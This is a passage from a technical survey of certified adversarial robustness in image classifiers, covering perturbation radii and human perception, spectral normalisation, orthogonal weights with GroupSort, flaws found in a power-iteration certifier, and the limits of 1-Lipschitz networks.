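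The trade-off would disappear with a distance that puts every input closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned, and they prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying perfectly. With an aligned distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because any new image would be closest to the example of its own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance that is 1 between different images of the same class and 2 between images of different classes. (Their proof uses 0 and 1, but a metric can't be 0 between different images.) So finding an aligned distance first is not an easier way to solve classification. The proof doesn't rule out distances that are better than pixel distance but not perfectly aligned.

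The network on the line passes its test because the data set has no examples between 4 and 11. MNIST has similar gaps. Its digits are centred and upright, and nearly all their pixels are close to black or white, so half-faded digits like the altered ones hardly occur. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label in the data set and survive large changes to the image, but don't define the digit. For the digit 8, Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than ½ as such a feature. This number predicts an 8 fairly well on MNIST, and a change of 0.4 per pixel hardly affects it, because a change that size can't push a black pixel above ½ or a white one below.

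They also built an artificial task with this property. In a simplified version, each input is two numbers. The first is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label for 99% of the data set. A classifier that uses only the second number is 99% accurate against the original labels, even if an attacker can change both numbers by up to 0.9. But a change of 0.9 is enough to flip the sign of the first number, and with it the true label, so the attacker can make this classifier wrong every time.

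In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack if the missing condition holds, meaning that the true label never changes within the certified radius around any image from the data distribution. They call their assumptions mild, partly because earlier work found that differently labelled images tend to be at least two radii apart. But that separation doesn't guarantee the condition. The two examples on the line are 7 apart, more than twice the radius of 3, and the true label still changes at a distance of 2. People have to judge where the meaning changes, because the distances a computer can measure between labelled images don't determine it.

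Mangal and colleagues still defend norm balls as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses. They argue that nobody can specify semantic similarity formally, and that an attacker could fool a learned similarity measure along with the classifier. This defence works for radii that meet their condition, but it doesn't justify certifying MNIST at 0.4.

### Radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Experiments on CIFAR-10 usually allow each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, about 0.03, which is a tenth or less of the MNIST limits. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues treat changes of this size as imperceptible in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022). At 16/255, they show a frog that has begun to look like a deer, and at 32/255 they say that many images change class. Training a network to keep the label "frog" on the deer-like image gives it contradictory training signals,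 which they blame for a loss of accuracy on unaltered images. With one standard method, this accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9% when the training limit rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

Even 8/255 is too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images within this limit and fooled their best network on 2,629 of them. Three people labelled those 2,629 and were right about 64% of the time. Using these labels and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 images no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

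That comes to about 280 images, or 3% of the test set, on which a certificate at 8/255 for the original label would guarantee an answer that most of the raters rejected. The estimate is rough because all three raters belonged to the research team and also made some mistakes on the unaltered versions, though far fewer. The attack was designed to fool the network, so a search aimed at people might find more. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture audience that mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain at the same limit. This is weak evidence because the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes.

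Researchers can also stop counting such images as failures. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines an adversarial change as one that leaves the true label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 images from the benchmark, which raises their network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

These results help to locate the radius at which a Euclidean ball around an image begins to include changes of meaning. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Sharif and colleagues had shown that people misread many images at a distance of 6, and Bartoldson and colleagues' images show that people misread at least a few at 1.74 or less. The certified radius of 0.24 in Brau and colleagues' example is about a seventh of 1.74. Brau and colleagues also say that a method must make its certificates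 large enough to be useful, but for some CIFAR-10 images the certified ball would include changes of meaning at a radius of 1.74 or less.

Two photographs at ImageNet's usual size, 224 × 224 pixels, can be farther apart than two MNIST digits, but changing a small object moves a photograph only a small part of that distance. Repainting a patch of 10 × 10 pixels moves it by at most √300, or 17.3, however large the photograph is. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of 19, while random noise that moved the image equally far was imperceptible.

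Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how less obvious changes affect people. They computed the changes with a network adversarially trained at a Euclidean radius of 3, then showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. At a distance of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal; by comparison, two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Changes computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

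When Gaziv and colleagues changed images to make people see a particular animal, a distance of about 9 was enough for people to choose that animal more than 10% of the time. That corresponds to about 1.3 at CIFAR-10's resolution, close to the 1.74 above, although the two studies measured different things.

At smaller radii, a network need not be too invariant, but training could still make it so. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that when digits were altered by much more than 0.1 per pixel, even networks trained against changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. On Gaziv and colleagues' photographs, an adversarially trained network was instead still too sensitive to the changes tested. People needed changes about twice as large before their answers changed as often as the network's. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question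 whether robustness to small changes helps against large ones that leave a network's answer the same.

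## Spectral normalisation in a ReLU classifier

Spectral normalisation controls the product bound on a network's Lipschitz constant by rescaling each layer's weights. A classifier for two-pixel images is small enough to show each step.

Suppose the classifier decides which of two pixels is brighter. Its first layer multiplies the image (x₁, x₂) by a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then applies ReLU. Its last layer multiplies the result by a matrix V with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives two scores. For the image (0.8, 0.2), the first layer returns (1.8, 1.2), the scores are 0.6 and −0.6, and the margin is 1.2. The nearest image on the boundary between the classes is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.42, so a perfect certificate would have that radius.

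W triples changes along (1, 1), where both pixels brighten together, and preserves changes along (1, −1), where one brightens as the other darkens. Its spectral norm is therefore 3. V has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 6. The certified radius is 1.2 / (6√2) = 0.14, which is a third of the true distance.

### Power iteration

Real layers are much larger, and calculating all their singular values after every training step would be slow. The usual shortcut is power iteration, which Luo and colleagues trace to a 1929 paper by Mises and Pollaczek-Geiringer. It starts with any vector v. Each round multiplies v by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1. This magnifies v most along the direction that W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction. The length of Wv is the current estimate of the spectral norm.

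Starting from v = (1, 0), Wv is (2, 1) and the first estimate is √5, or 2.236. Multiplying (2, 1) by the transpose of W gives (5, 4), which rescales to the unit vector (0.78, 0.62). The second estimate is 2.984 and the third is 2.9998. The true value is 3.

Spectral normalisation then divides W by the estimate, giving a matrix with rows of about (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67) and a spectral norm of 1. A common variant multiplies the weights by c/σ only when the estimate σ exceeds a chosen cap c. The caps multiply across layers, so with c = 2, ten layers could together stretch a distance by a factor of 1,024.

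Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large spectral norms in 2013 but gave no algorithm. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues tried to make image classifiers harder to fool by keeping their weight matrices close to orthogonal, meaning that all the singular values are close to 1. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), Yoshida and Miyato added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms, to improve accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10 this raised one classifier's accuracy from 89.8% to 90.4%, or from 85.8% to 88.5% when each training step used 4,096 images. The penalty discourages large norms but doesn't fix them at any particular value.

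In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) replaced the penalty with division. A generative adversarial network pairs a generator, which makes images, with a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. A discriminator that separates the two perfectly can leave the generator with no gradient to learn from, so Miyato and colleagues limited how steep the discriminator could be. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) still lists the method among the practical options for this.

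Weights change little between training steps, so the vector v from one step is a good starting point for the next. Yoshida and Miyato found that a single round per step was enough. When Miyato and colleagues checked their normalised layers, the spectral norms stayed between about 1 and 1.05. An error of 5% hardly matters for training a generator, but in a certificate it compounds across layers. Ten layers with a norm of 1.05 can together stretch distances by a factor of 1.63.

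### Reshaped convolution kernels

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Yoshida and Miyato flattened the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and normalised it, as did Miyato and colleagues. That matrix's spectral norm limits the output at one position of the kernel, but the whole convolution can stretch an image further because neighbouring positions overlap.

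For example, a 3 × 3 kernel for greyscale images, with all nine weights equal to 1/3, flattens to a single row of length √(9 × 1/9) = 1, so normalisation does not change it. But if we ignore the edges, an evenly grey image of brightness b produces output pixels of 9 × b/3 = 3b. The layer therefore triples the length of this image, and five such layers would multiply it by 243, although each kernel is normalised.

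Cisse and colleagues had already bounded how far a convolutional layer's Lipschitz constant can exceed the norm of its flattened kernel. In one dimension, a kernel of width 2k + 1 uses each input value up to 2k + 1 times, so the layer's constant is at most √(2k + 1) times that norm. For a 3 × 3 kernel, which uses each pixel up to nine times, the factor is 3. They therefore divide the layer's output by this factor. The resulting bound is safe but can be loose. A kernel with 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere copies the image and has a true norm of 1, yet dividing by 3 shrinks every distance to a third.

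The norms of the flattened kernel and the convolution differ by a factor that depends on the weights as well as on stride and padding. The factor is 1 for the copying kernel and 3 for the averaging kernel, so no single correction is exact for both. Miyato and colleagues remark in a footnote that stride and padding change the norm only by a predefined factor, which leaves out the effect of the weights.

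The spectral norm can be calculated exactly if the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, because it then acts on each spatial frequency separately. With one channel, the convolution multiplies each frequency by a single number, and the largest absolute value of these numbers is the spectral norm. For the averaging kernel, the largest value is 3, at frequency zero, which corresponds to an evenly grey image. With several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix, and the convolution's spectral norm is the largest of these matrices' spectral norms. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) computes these norms exactly or, with less computation, estimates them using a few rounds of power iteration.

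### How the constraint uses up the margin

Normalising the finished two-pixel classifier doesn't improve its certificate, because it divides the margin and the Lipschitz bound by the same factor of 6. The benefit must come from training under the constraint, which stops the network from increasing its margins just by enlarging its weights.

Training may still produce weights that shrink useful differences more than the constraint requires. W/3 preserves changes in overall brightness but shrinks the difference between the pixels, which is all this classifier needs, to a third. Capping the largest singular value does not prevent the others from being small. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) point out in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that spectral normalisation permits weights whose singular values are all 1, but that training rarely produces them. Ten layers like W/3 would shrink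 the difference between the pixels by a factor of 59,049. Training gradients pass backwards through the same matrices, so they can shrink just as quickly.

ReLU also removes part of the signal, and part of the gradient with it. For any one image, as Yoshida and Miyato note, it acts as a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others. The two-pixel example avoids this loss because brightness can't be negative, so both units are always positive, but this also makes the classifier linear. A ReLU network has to switch units off for some inputs to compute anything nonlinear.

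The absolute value function illustrates this limitation. Suppose a classifier with one input x must output "yes" when |x| > 1 and "no" when |x| < 1. The ideal single score, with positive values meaning "yes", is |x| − 1. Its magnitude equals the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, so a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant of 1 is exact.

A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Each pair has spectral norm √2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, although the true constant is 1. Dividing each pair by √2 satisfies the constraint but reduces the output to |x|/2. At x = 3, which is 2 from the boundary, the best score is then 1, so the certificate covers only half the distance.

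No other network with one hidden layer does better. For an output s|x|, the slope changes by 2s at zero, from −s to s. A unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a changes the slope by at most |aw|, and these products add up to at most 1 when both weight vectors have length at most 1. So s is at most ½.

More layers reduce the gap but can't eliminate it. Anil and colleagues prove that if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the gradient of a ReLU network's single output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. The gradient's length is at most the product of the layers' norms, so if it is 1, no layer can shrink it. But ReLU shrinks the gradient whenever it switches off a unit that the last layer uses. Every unit in use must therefore be on for almost all inputs, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged. The last two layers then merge into a single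 linear layer, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and isn't linear, so such a network can't represent it.

This is a limit on what plain ReLU networks can represent, whereas the small singular values of W/3 result from training. Brau and colleagues report a later proof that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove the limit for functions with a single output.

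Anil and colleagues also looked for the effect in networks trained on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was close to 8, even though they kept its weights orthogonal. Without a constraint, almost no ReLU unit was positive for more than 40% of the training images. Under the tightest constraint, about 10% of units were positive for every image and so acted linearly. Anil and colleagues say it isn't clear how much this reduces what the network can represent.

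### Orthogonal weights and GroupSort

Anil and colleagues address this by preserving the gradient's length in every layer, which requires changing both the activation and the weights. Their activation, GroupSort, divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger value of each pair followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the values, so none are lost, but it is still nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input.

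GroupSort can represent the absolute value exactly. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, and MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. Outgoing weights of (1, −1)/√2 then give |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

For the weights, Anil and colleagues use Björck and Bowie's 1971 method for finding the closest orthogonal matrix. In its simplest form, each step replaces a singular value s by (3s − s³)/2, which leaves 1 unchanged. The smaller singular value of W/3 rises from 0.33 to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999 in five steps, and the matrix approaches the identity, which passes the image on unchanged. With V/2 as its last layer, the two-pixel classifier then gives the image (0.8, 0.2) scores of 0.3 and −0.3. The certified radius is 0.6/√2 = 0.42, the full distance to the boundary.

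Parseval networks use nearly the same update, replacing s by (1 + β)s − βs³, which is identical at β = 0.5. But Anil and colleagues note that Parseval training commonly uses a β of about 0.0003. At that rate, raising a singular value from 0.33 to 0.97 takes about 8,000 steps instead of four, and the training gradient can pull the weights away from orthogonality in the meantime. The weights are therefore only roughly orthogonal, and their norms may exceed 1.

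To compare Björck's method with spectral normalisation, Anil and colleagues trained networks to give high scores to samples from one distribution and low scores to samples from another. The Wasserstein distance is the largest gap between the two average scores that any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve. They chose pairs of distributions for which this distance is exactly 1 and the best function is a cone with slope 1 everywhere, the many-dimensional version of the absolute value. The closer a network's gap is to 1, the more of its permitted slope it has learned to use.

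Each network had three hidden layers of 512 units, and each method had its own tuned learning rate. The networks with Björck's method came closer to the correct distance and needed fewer training steps. Their advantage grew with the number of input dimensions. Since spectral normalisation also permits orthogonal weights, the difference must come from training.

The gap also depended on the activation. On cones with 128 input dimensions, three-layer networks achieved a gap of 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin and 1.00 with GroupSort sorting the whole layer as one group. With 512 dimensions, the gaps were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00.

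Another experiment varied both parts of the remedy. It used three-layer networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real MNIST digits and generated ones. Apart from sampling error, a 1-Lipschitz network can't overestimate this distance, so a higher estimate is better.

| Weights | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Björck's method | 1.40 | 2.16 |

Each change alone raised the estimate by nearly half, and the two together more than doubled it. But a slope of 1 everywhere helps in all these tasks, while a classifier mainly needs its scores to be steep between an image and the nearest boundary, so it may well gain less.

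Miyato and colleagues had also argued against orthogonal weights, because they give every direction full strength, even those the network should ignore. When they widened the last layers of their discriminators, the quality of the generated images fell with a penalty for non-orthogonal weights but not with spectral normalisation. They also found that spectral normalisation kept more directions in use than two other common weight constraints did. Spectral normalisation is therefore wasteful compared with orthogonal weights, but not with every alternative.

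Björck's method is also slow, because it multiplies whole matrices, whereas power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector. Anil and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds for one step on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and 0.21 seconds for ten. They saved time by running two or three steps per pass during training and 15 or more at the end. The finished weights can be stored, so classifying an image takes no longer than before. Later methods have made orthogonal weights practical in much larger networks.

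### Certificates from underestimated norms

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm of a weight matrix W from below, because each estimate is the length of Wv for some unit vector v, and the spectral norm is the largest such length. If the estimate is too small, dividing W by it leaves the layer with a norm above 1, and certificates that assume a norm of 1 are then too large.

In the example, stopping at the first estimate would divide W by 2.236 and leave a norm of 1.34. For the classifier that compares the two pixels, the certified radius rises from 0.14 to 0.19. This is still below the true distance of 0.42, so the certificate remains valid despite the error because the bound is loose. An error in the norm is most dangerous in the networks whose bounds are tightest. If the last layer instead tests whether the total brightness x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the classifier depends on exactly the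 direction that W stretches most, and its bound has no slack. The image (0.8, 0.6) is 0.28 from the boundary, but its certified radius would be 0.38.

A poor starting vector can make the estimate worse. If power iteration starts exactly along (1, −1), it returns 1 in every round instead of the largest singular value, 3. A random start makes this very unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a certifier that used power iteration. The certifier is part of GloRo, a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). GloRo adds an extra output to the classifier, which the classifier returns whenever its prediction isn't certified at the chosen radius. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the certifier's code, in addition to the general problem with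 power iteration.

The most damaging flaw was in the rescaling of v. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a billionth to v's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights are small, this addition is no longer negligible, and v shrinks in every round. Tobler and colleagues exploited this flaw with an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which hardly affects the network's true Lipschitz constant. But the program's estimate of the constant fell sharply, and the program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

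A second error made the program certify, at any radius, any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. The third error came from rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every input.

The remedy for underestimated norms is to approach the true value from above. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M by MᵀM. Each round squares the singular values, so the largest increasingly dominates. The square root of the sum of all squared entries, called the Frobenius norm, is never smaller than the largest singular value. After n rounds, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For W, the two methods close in on 3 from opposite sides:

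| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier based on Gram iteration and used a program verifier to check a proof that its code is correct. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original GloRo program. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, it certified 46.12%, compared with 46.42% for GloRo. For networks that nobody has tampered with, the safe bounds therefore lose almost no certificates, and power iteration probably causes few false ones. False certificates are a greater danger when someone downloads a network from a source they don't trust. The safe bounds took far longer to compute, 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, because the program used exact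 fractions.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) made the calculation orders of magnitude faster by using ordinary computer arithmetic and tracking the rounding errors. But a certificate can still be false when the norms are correct, because the classifier also rounds its numbers. On three normally trained networks, Murray found no counterexample within the standard radius of any certified test image. Murray then added a million to each unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. The spectral norms stayed the same and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the larger numbers produced larger rounding errors. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. Murray's new certifier adds a separate bound on rounding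 error and rejects all 24.

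## Which classifiers a Lipschitz bound rules out

A Lipschitz bound restricts the functions a network can represent, but not the labels it can assign, which depend only on the order of its scores. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every label the same. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function equals 2x, but halving 2x gives x, which is 1-Lipschitz and has the same sign everywhere. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this argument against the common belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are inherently worse classifiers.

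Dividing a classifier by its Lipschitz constant also leaves its certified radii unchanged, and they may be tiny. The useful question is therefore how large a margin a 1-Lipschitz function can have while still labeling the data correctly.

### A classifier made from distances

Let A and B be two classes at least 2r apart, meaning that every member of A is at a distance of at least 2r from every member of B. Write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the closest member of A, and define

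f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / 2.

The classifier answers "A" when f is positive and "B" when it is negative.

This function is 1-Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality, d(x′, A) is at most d(x′, x) + d(x, A). The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so moving from x to x′ changes the distance to A by at most d(x, x′), and likewise the distance to B. The difference between the two distances therefore changes by at most 2d(x, x′), and dividing by 2 gives the bound.

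The function f also separates the classes. If x belongs to A, then d(x, A) = 0 and d(x, B) ≥ 2r, so f(x) ≥ r. If x belongs to B, then f(x) ≤ −r. With a single score, the label can't change until the score reaches zero, so |f(x)| is a certified radius. Every member of both classes therefore has a certified radius of at least r.

No 1-Lipschitz function can improve on this for the closest pair. If a and b are 2r apart, their scores differ by at most 2r, so at least one score lies within r of zero.

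In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove the same result with a rescaled version of f. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds in any metric, including an edit distance between texts. The choice of metric determines r. In pixel distance, for example, the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits are 2.83 apart, so no 1-Lipschitz classifier can label both correctly and certify both at a radius above 1.41.

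### Signed distance functions

The construction can understate how safe an input is. Suppose A contains the numbers 0 and 1, and B contains only 5. The boundary is at 3, where f is zero. At 1 the score is 2, which equals the distance to the boundary, but at 0 the score is only 2.5, although the boundary is 3 away.

A signed distance function removes this shortfall. Its value is the distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other, so its value at 0 is 3. In Euclidean distance this function is 1-Lipschitz too. For two points on the same side, this follows from the triangle inequality. For two points on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of that line. The argument doesn't carry over to every metric, because the second case needs a boundary point between the two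 points. Between two texts, for example, there may be no intermediate text on the boundary.

Béthune and colleagues use signed distance functions to prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce any two-class labelling in which each class is a closed set (one that includes its own edge). The function has slope 1 almost everywhere, and its certificates equal the true distances to the boundary. They prove a similar result for more than two classes. The boundary can be arbitrarily intricate, and to demonstrate this they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a fractal curve, drawn to its fourth level of detail.

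### How the loss trades accuracy for margin

If 1-Lipschitz functions can draw any boundary, why do 1-Lipschitz networks so often have low accuracy? Béthune and colleagues put part of the blame on the training loss. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss on an example is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where y is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and τ is a setting known as the temperature. Most software uses τ = 1. An unconstrained network can push this loss towards zero by enlarging its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, so the loss has to settle a compromise between examples, and τ determines which one.

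For example, suppose the training data are nine A examples at 0 and one B example at 1, with positive scores meaning A. The loss is lowest when the score falls as steeply as the constraint allows, so the B example scores 1 less than the A examples. At τ = 1, the best scores are 2.34 for A and 1.34 for B. The classifier gets the B example wrong because its score is positive, but the nine A examples have a certified radius of 2.34. At τ = 10, the best scores are 0.61 and −0.39, so all ten examples are classified correctly, but with much smaller radii. The classifier gets the B example right only when τ is above 2.83. Someone who tried only τ = 1 might well conclude that a 1-Lipschitz function can't separate these two points.

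Béthune and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They trained one small 1-Lipschitz design at six temperatures, without data augmentation, and measured accuracy and certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

| τ | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
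| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

Each column peaks at a different temperature, which is lower for larger radii. (Some papers, including the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, divide the scores by the temperature instead of multiplying, so a high temperature there has the opposite effect.) The certificates also became tighter as τ fell. At a radius of 0.28 and τ = 8, an attack left 46.2% of images correctly classified, but only 10.0% had a certificate. At τ = 0.25, the figures were 37.3% and 33.5%.

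With a well-chosen loss setting, another small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy. Lowering τ indefinitely can also hurt accuracy. In the limit, minimising the loss only maximises the average signed score, and Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, every function that maximises this average is wrong almost half the time.

### How far apart image classes are

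The distance construction needs a gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues measured this gap in four image data sets by finding the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances, next to the size of change that robustness experiments usually allow.

| Data set | Smallest gap, test to training | Smallest gap, training to training | Usual limit |
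|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The construction guarantees a radius r of half each gap, which exceeds the usual limit in every case. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the limit. Yang and colleagues first left out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is plainly mislabelled. Three images in Restricted ImageNet each appear with both a cat label and a dog label. No classifier can match both labels of a duplicated image.

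Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in these data sets. That is right for the images in them, but the gaps between classes mostly reflect how far apart any two photographs are in ℓ∞ distance. When Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels, the smallest gap between differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still four times the usual limit. The average distance to the closest differently labelled image barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. A robust 1-Lipschitz classifier therefore exists for random labels too.

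Béthune and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, on randomly labelled training images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. With cross-entropy at τ = 256, the network learned 99.9% of the labels, and 38% of the training images were classified both correctly and robustly at a radius of 0.14. With a loss that explicitly rewards margins of that size, it learned 99.8% of the labels, and 91% of the training images were classified both correctly and robustly. Accuracy on test images was 1%, the same as guessing, and no test image was classified both correctly and robustly.

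### Representing a classifier and learning it

Applying the distance construction to the training images alone gives the nearest-neighbour classifier. It labels every training image correctly, with the largest certified radius that the closest pair of differently labelled images allows. But with pixel distance it mislabels most new CIFAR-10 images. So even when a good 1-Lipschitz classifier exists, it may not be possible to find it from the available data.

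When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR-10 test images as well as the training images, accuracy under attack was 99.99%, so an ordinary architecture can represent a classifier that resists the attack on nearly all of these images. With normal adversarial training, accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed this gap for some methods, but a large gap remained.

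Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested networks with a 1-Lipschitz guarantee. After 3,000 epochs (passes through the data) without augmentation, these networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly, and one had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on it even at a Euclidean radius of 1. They did much worse on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert also built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy at radius 0.14, depending on the loss. They conclude that the amount of training data, not network capacity, is the current bottleneck, though they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

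One family of constructed tasks shows how robustness can need more data. Each input has many large coordinates, each 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates. A classifier can be accurate by reading only the tiny coordinate. But an attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires seeing nearly every combination of the large coordinates. For 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large coordinates, which have 65,536 combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, so on average any learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, even though a classifier with perfect robust accuracy exists.

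On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier can get much of its accuracy from faint patterns that a small change to the image can erase. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still labelled about 85% of test images correctly.

### Limits of constraining each layer

The results so far concern all 1-Lipschitz functions. A network in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz may represent only some of them. Todd Huster and coauthors showed in 2018 that ReLU networks of this kind can't represent the absolute value function. This example motivated activation functions that sort their inputs.

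*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a more severe limit for ℓ∞ distance. In this distance, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. A classifier with d inputs, each 0 or 1, might have to answer "yes" if at least one input is 1. Any two different input vectors are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the distance construction gives a certified radius of ½. A simple function that achieves this radius is the largest input minus ½.

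A network of such layers, with an ordinary activation applied to each unit separately, guarantees a much smaller radius. If we switch on each of the d inputs in turn, starting from all zeros each time, a first-layer unit changes by at most the absolute value of its weight on the switched input. These absolute values add up to at most 1, so the unit's changes over all d switches do too. A 1-Lipschitz activation can't increase them. Each later unit combines units from the previous layer with weights whose absolute values also add up to at most 1, so the same limit holds up to the final score. At least one of the d switches must therefore change the score by 1/d or less. The inputs before and after that switch need scores of opposite sign, so one of these scores is within 1/(2d) of zero. With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, the guaranteed radius falls from 0.5 to about 0.0006.

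Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1, including "all of them" and "most of them". They also prove that when such networks approximate the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1, their worst-case error is at least ½ − 1/(2d). Always answering ½ has a worst-case error of ½, so for large d the best network is hardly better than a constant. The theorem covers every 1-Lipschitz activation that works on one unit at a time, including the absolute value, which preserves the length of the gradient, so the loss of gradient in ReLU can't fully explain the limit.

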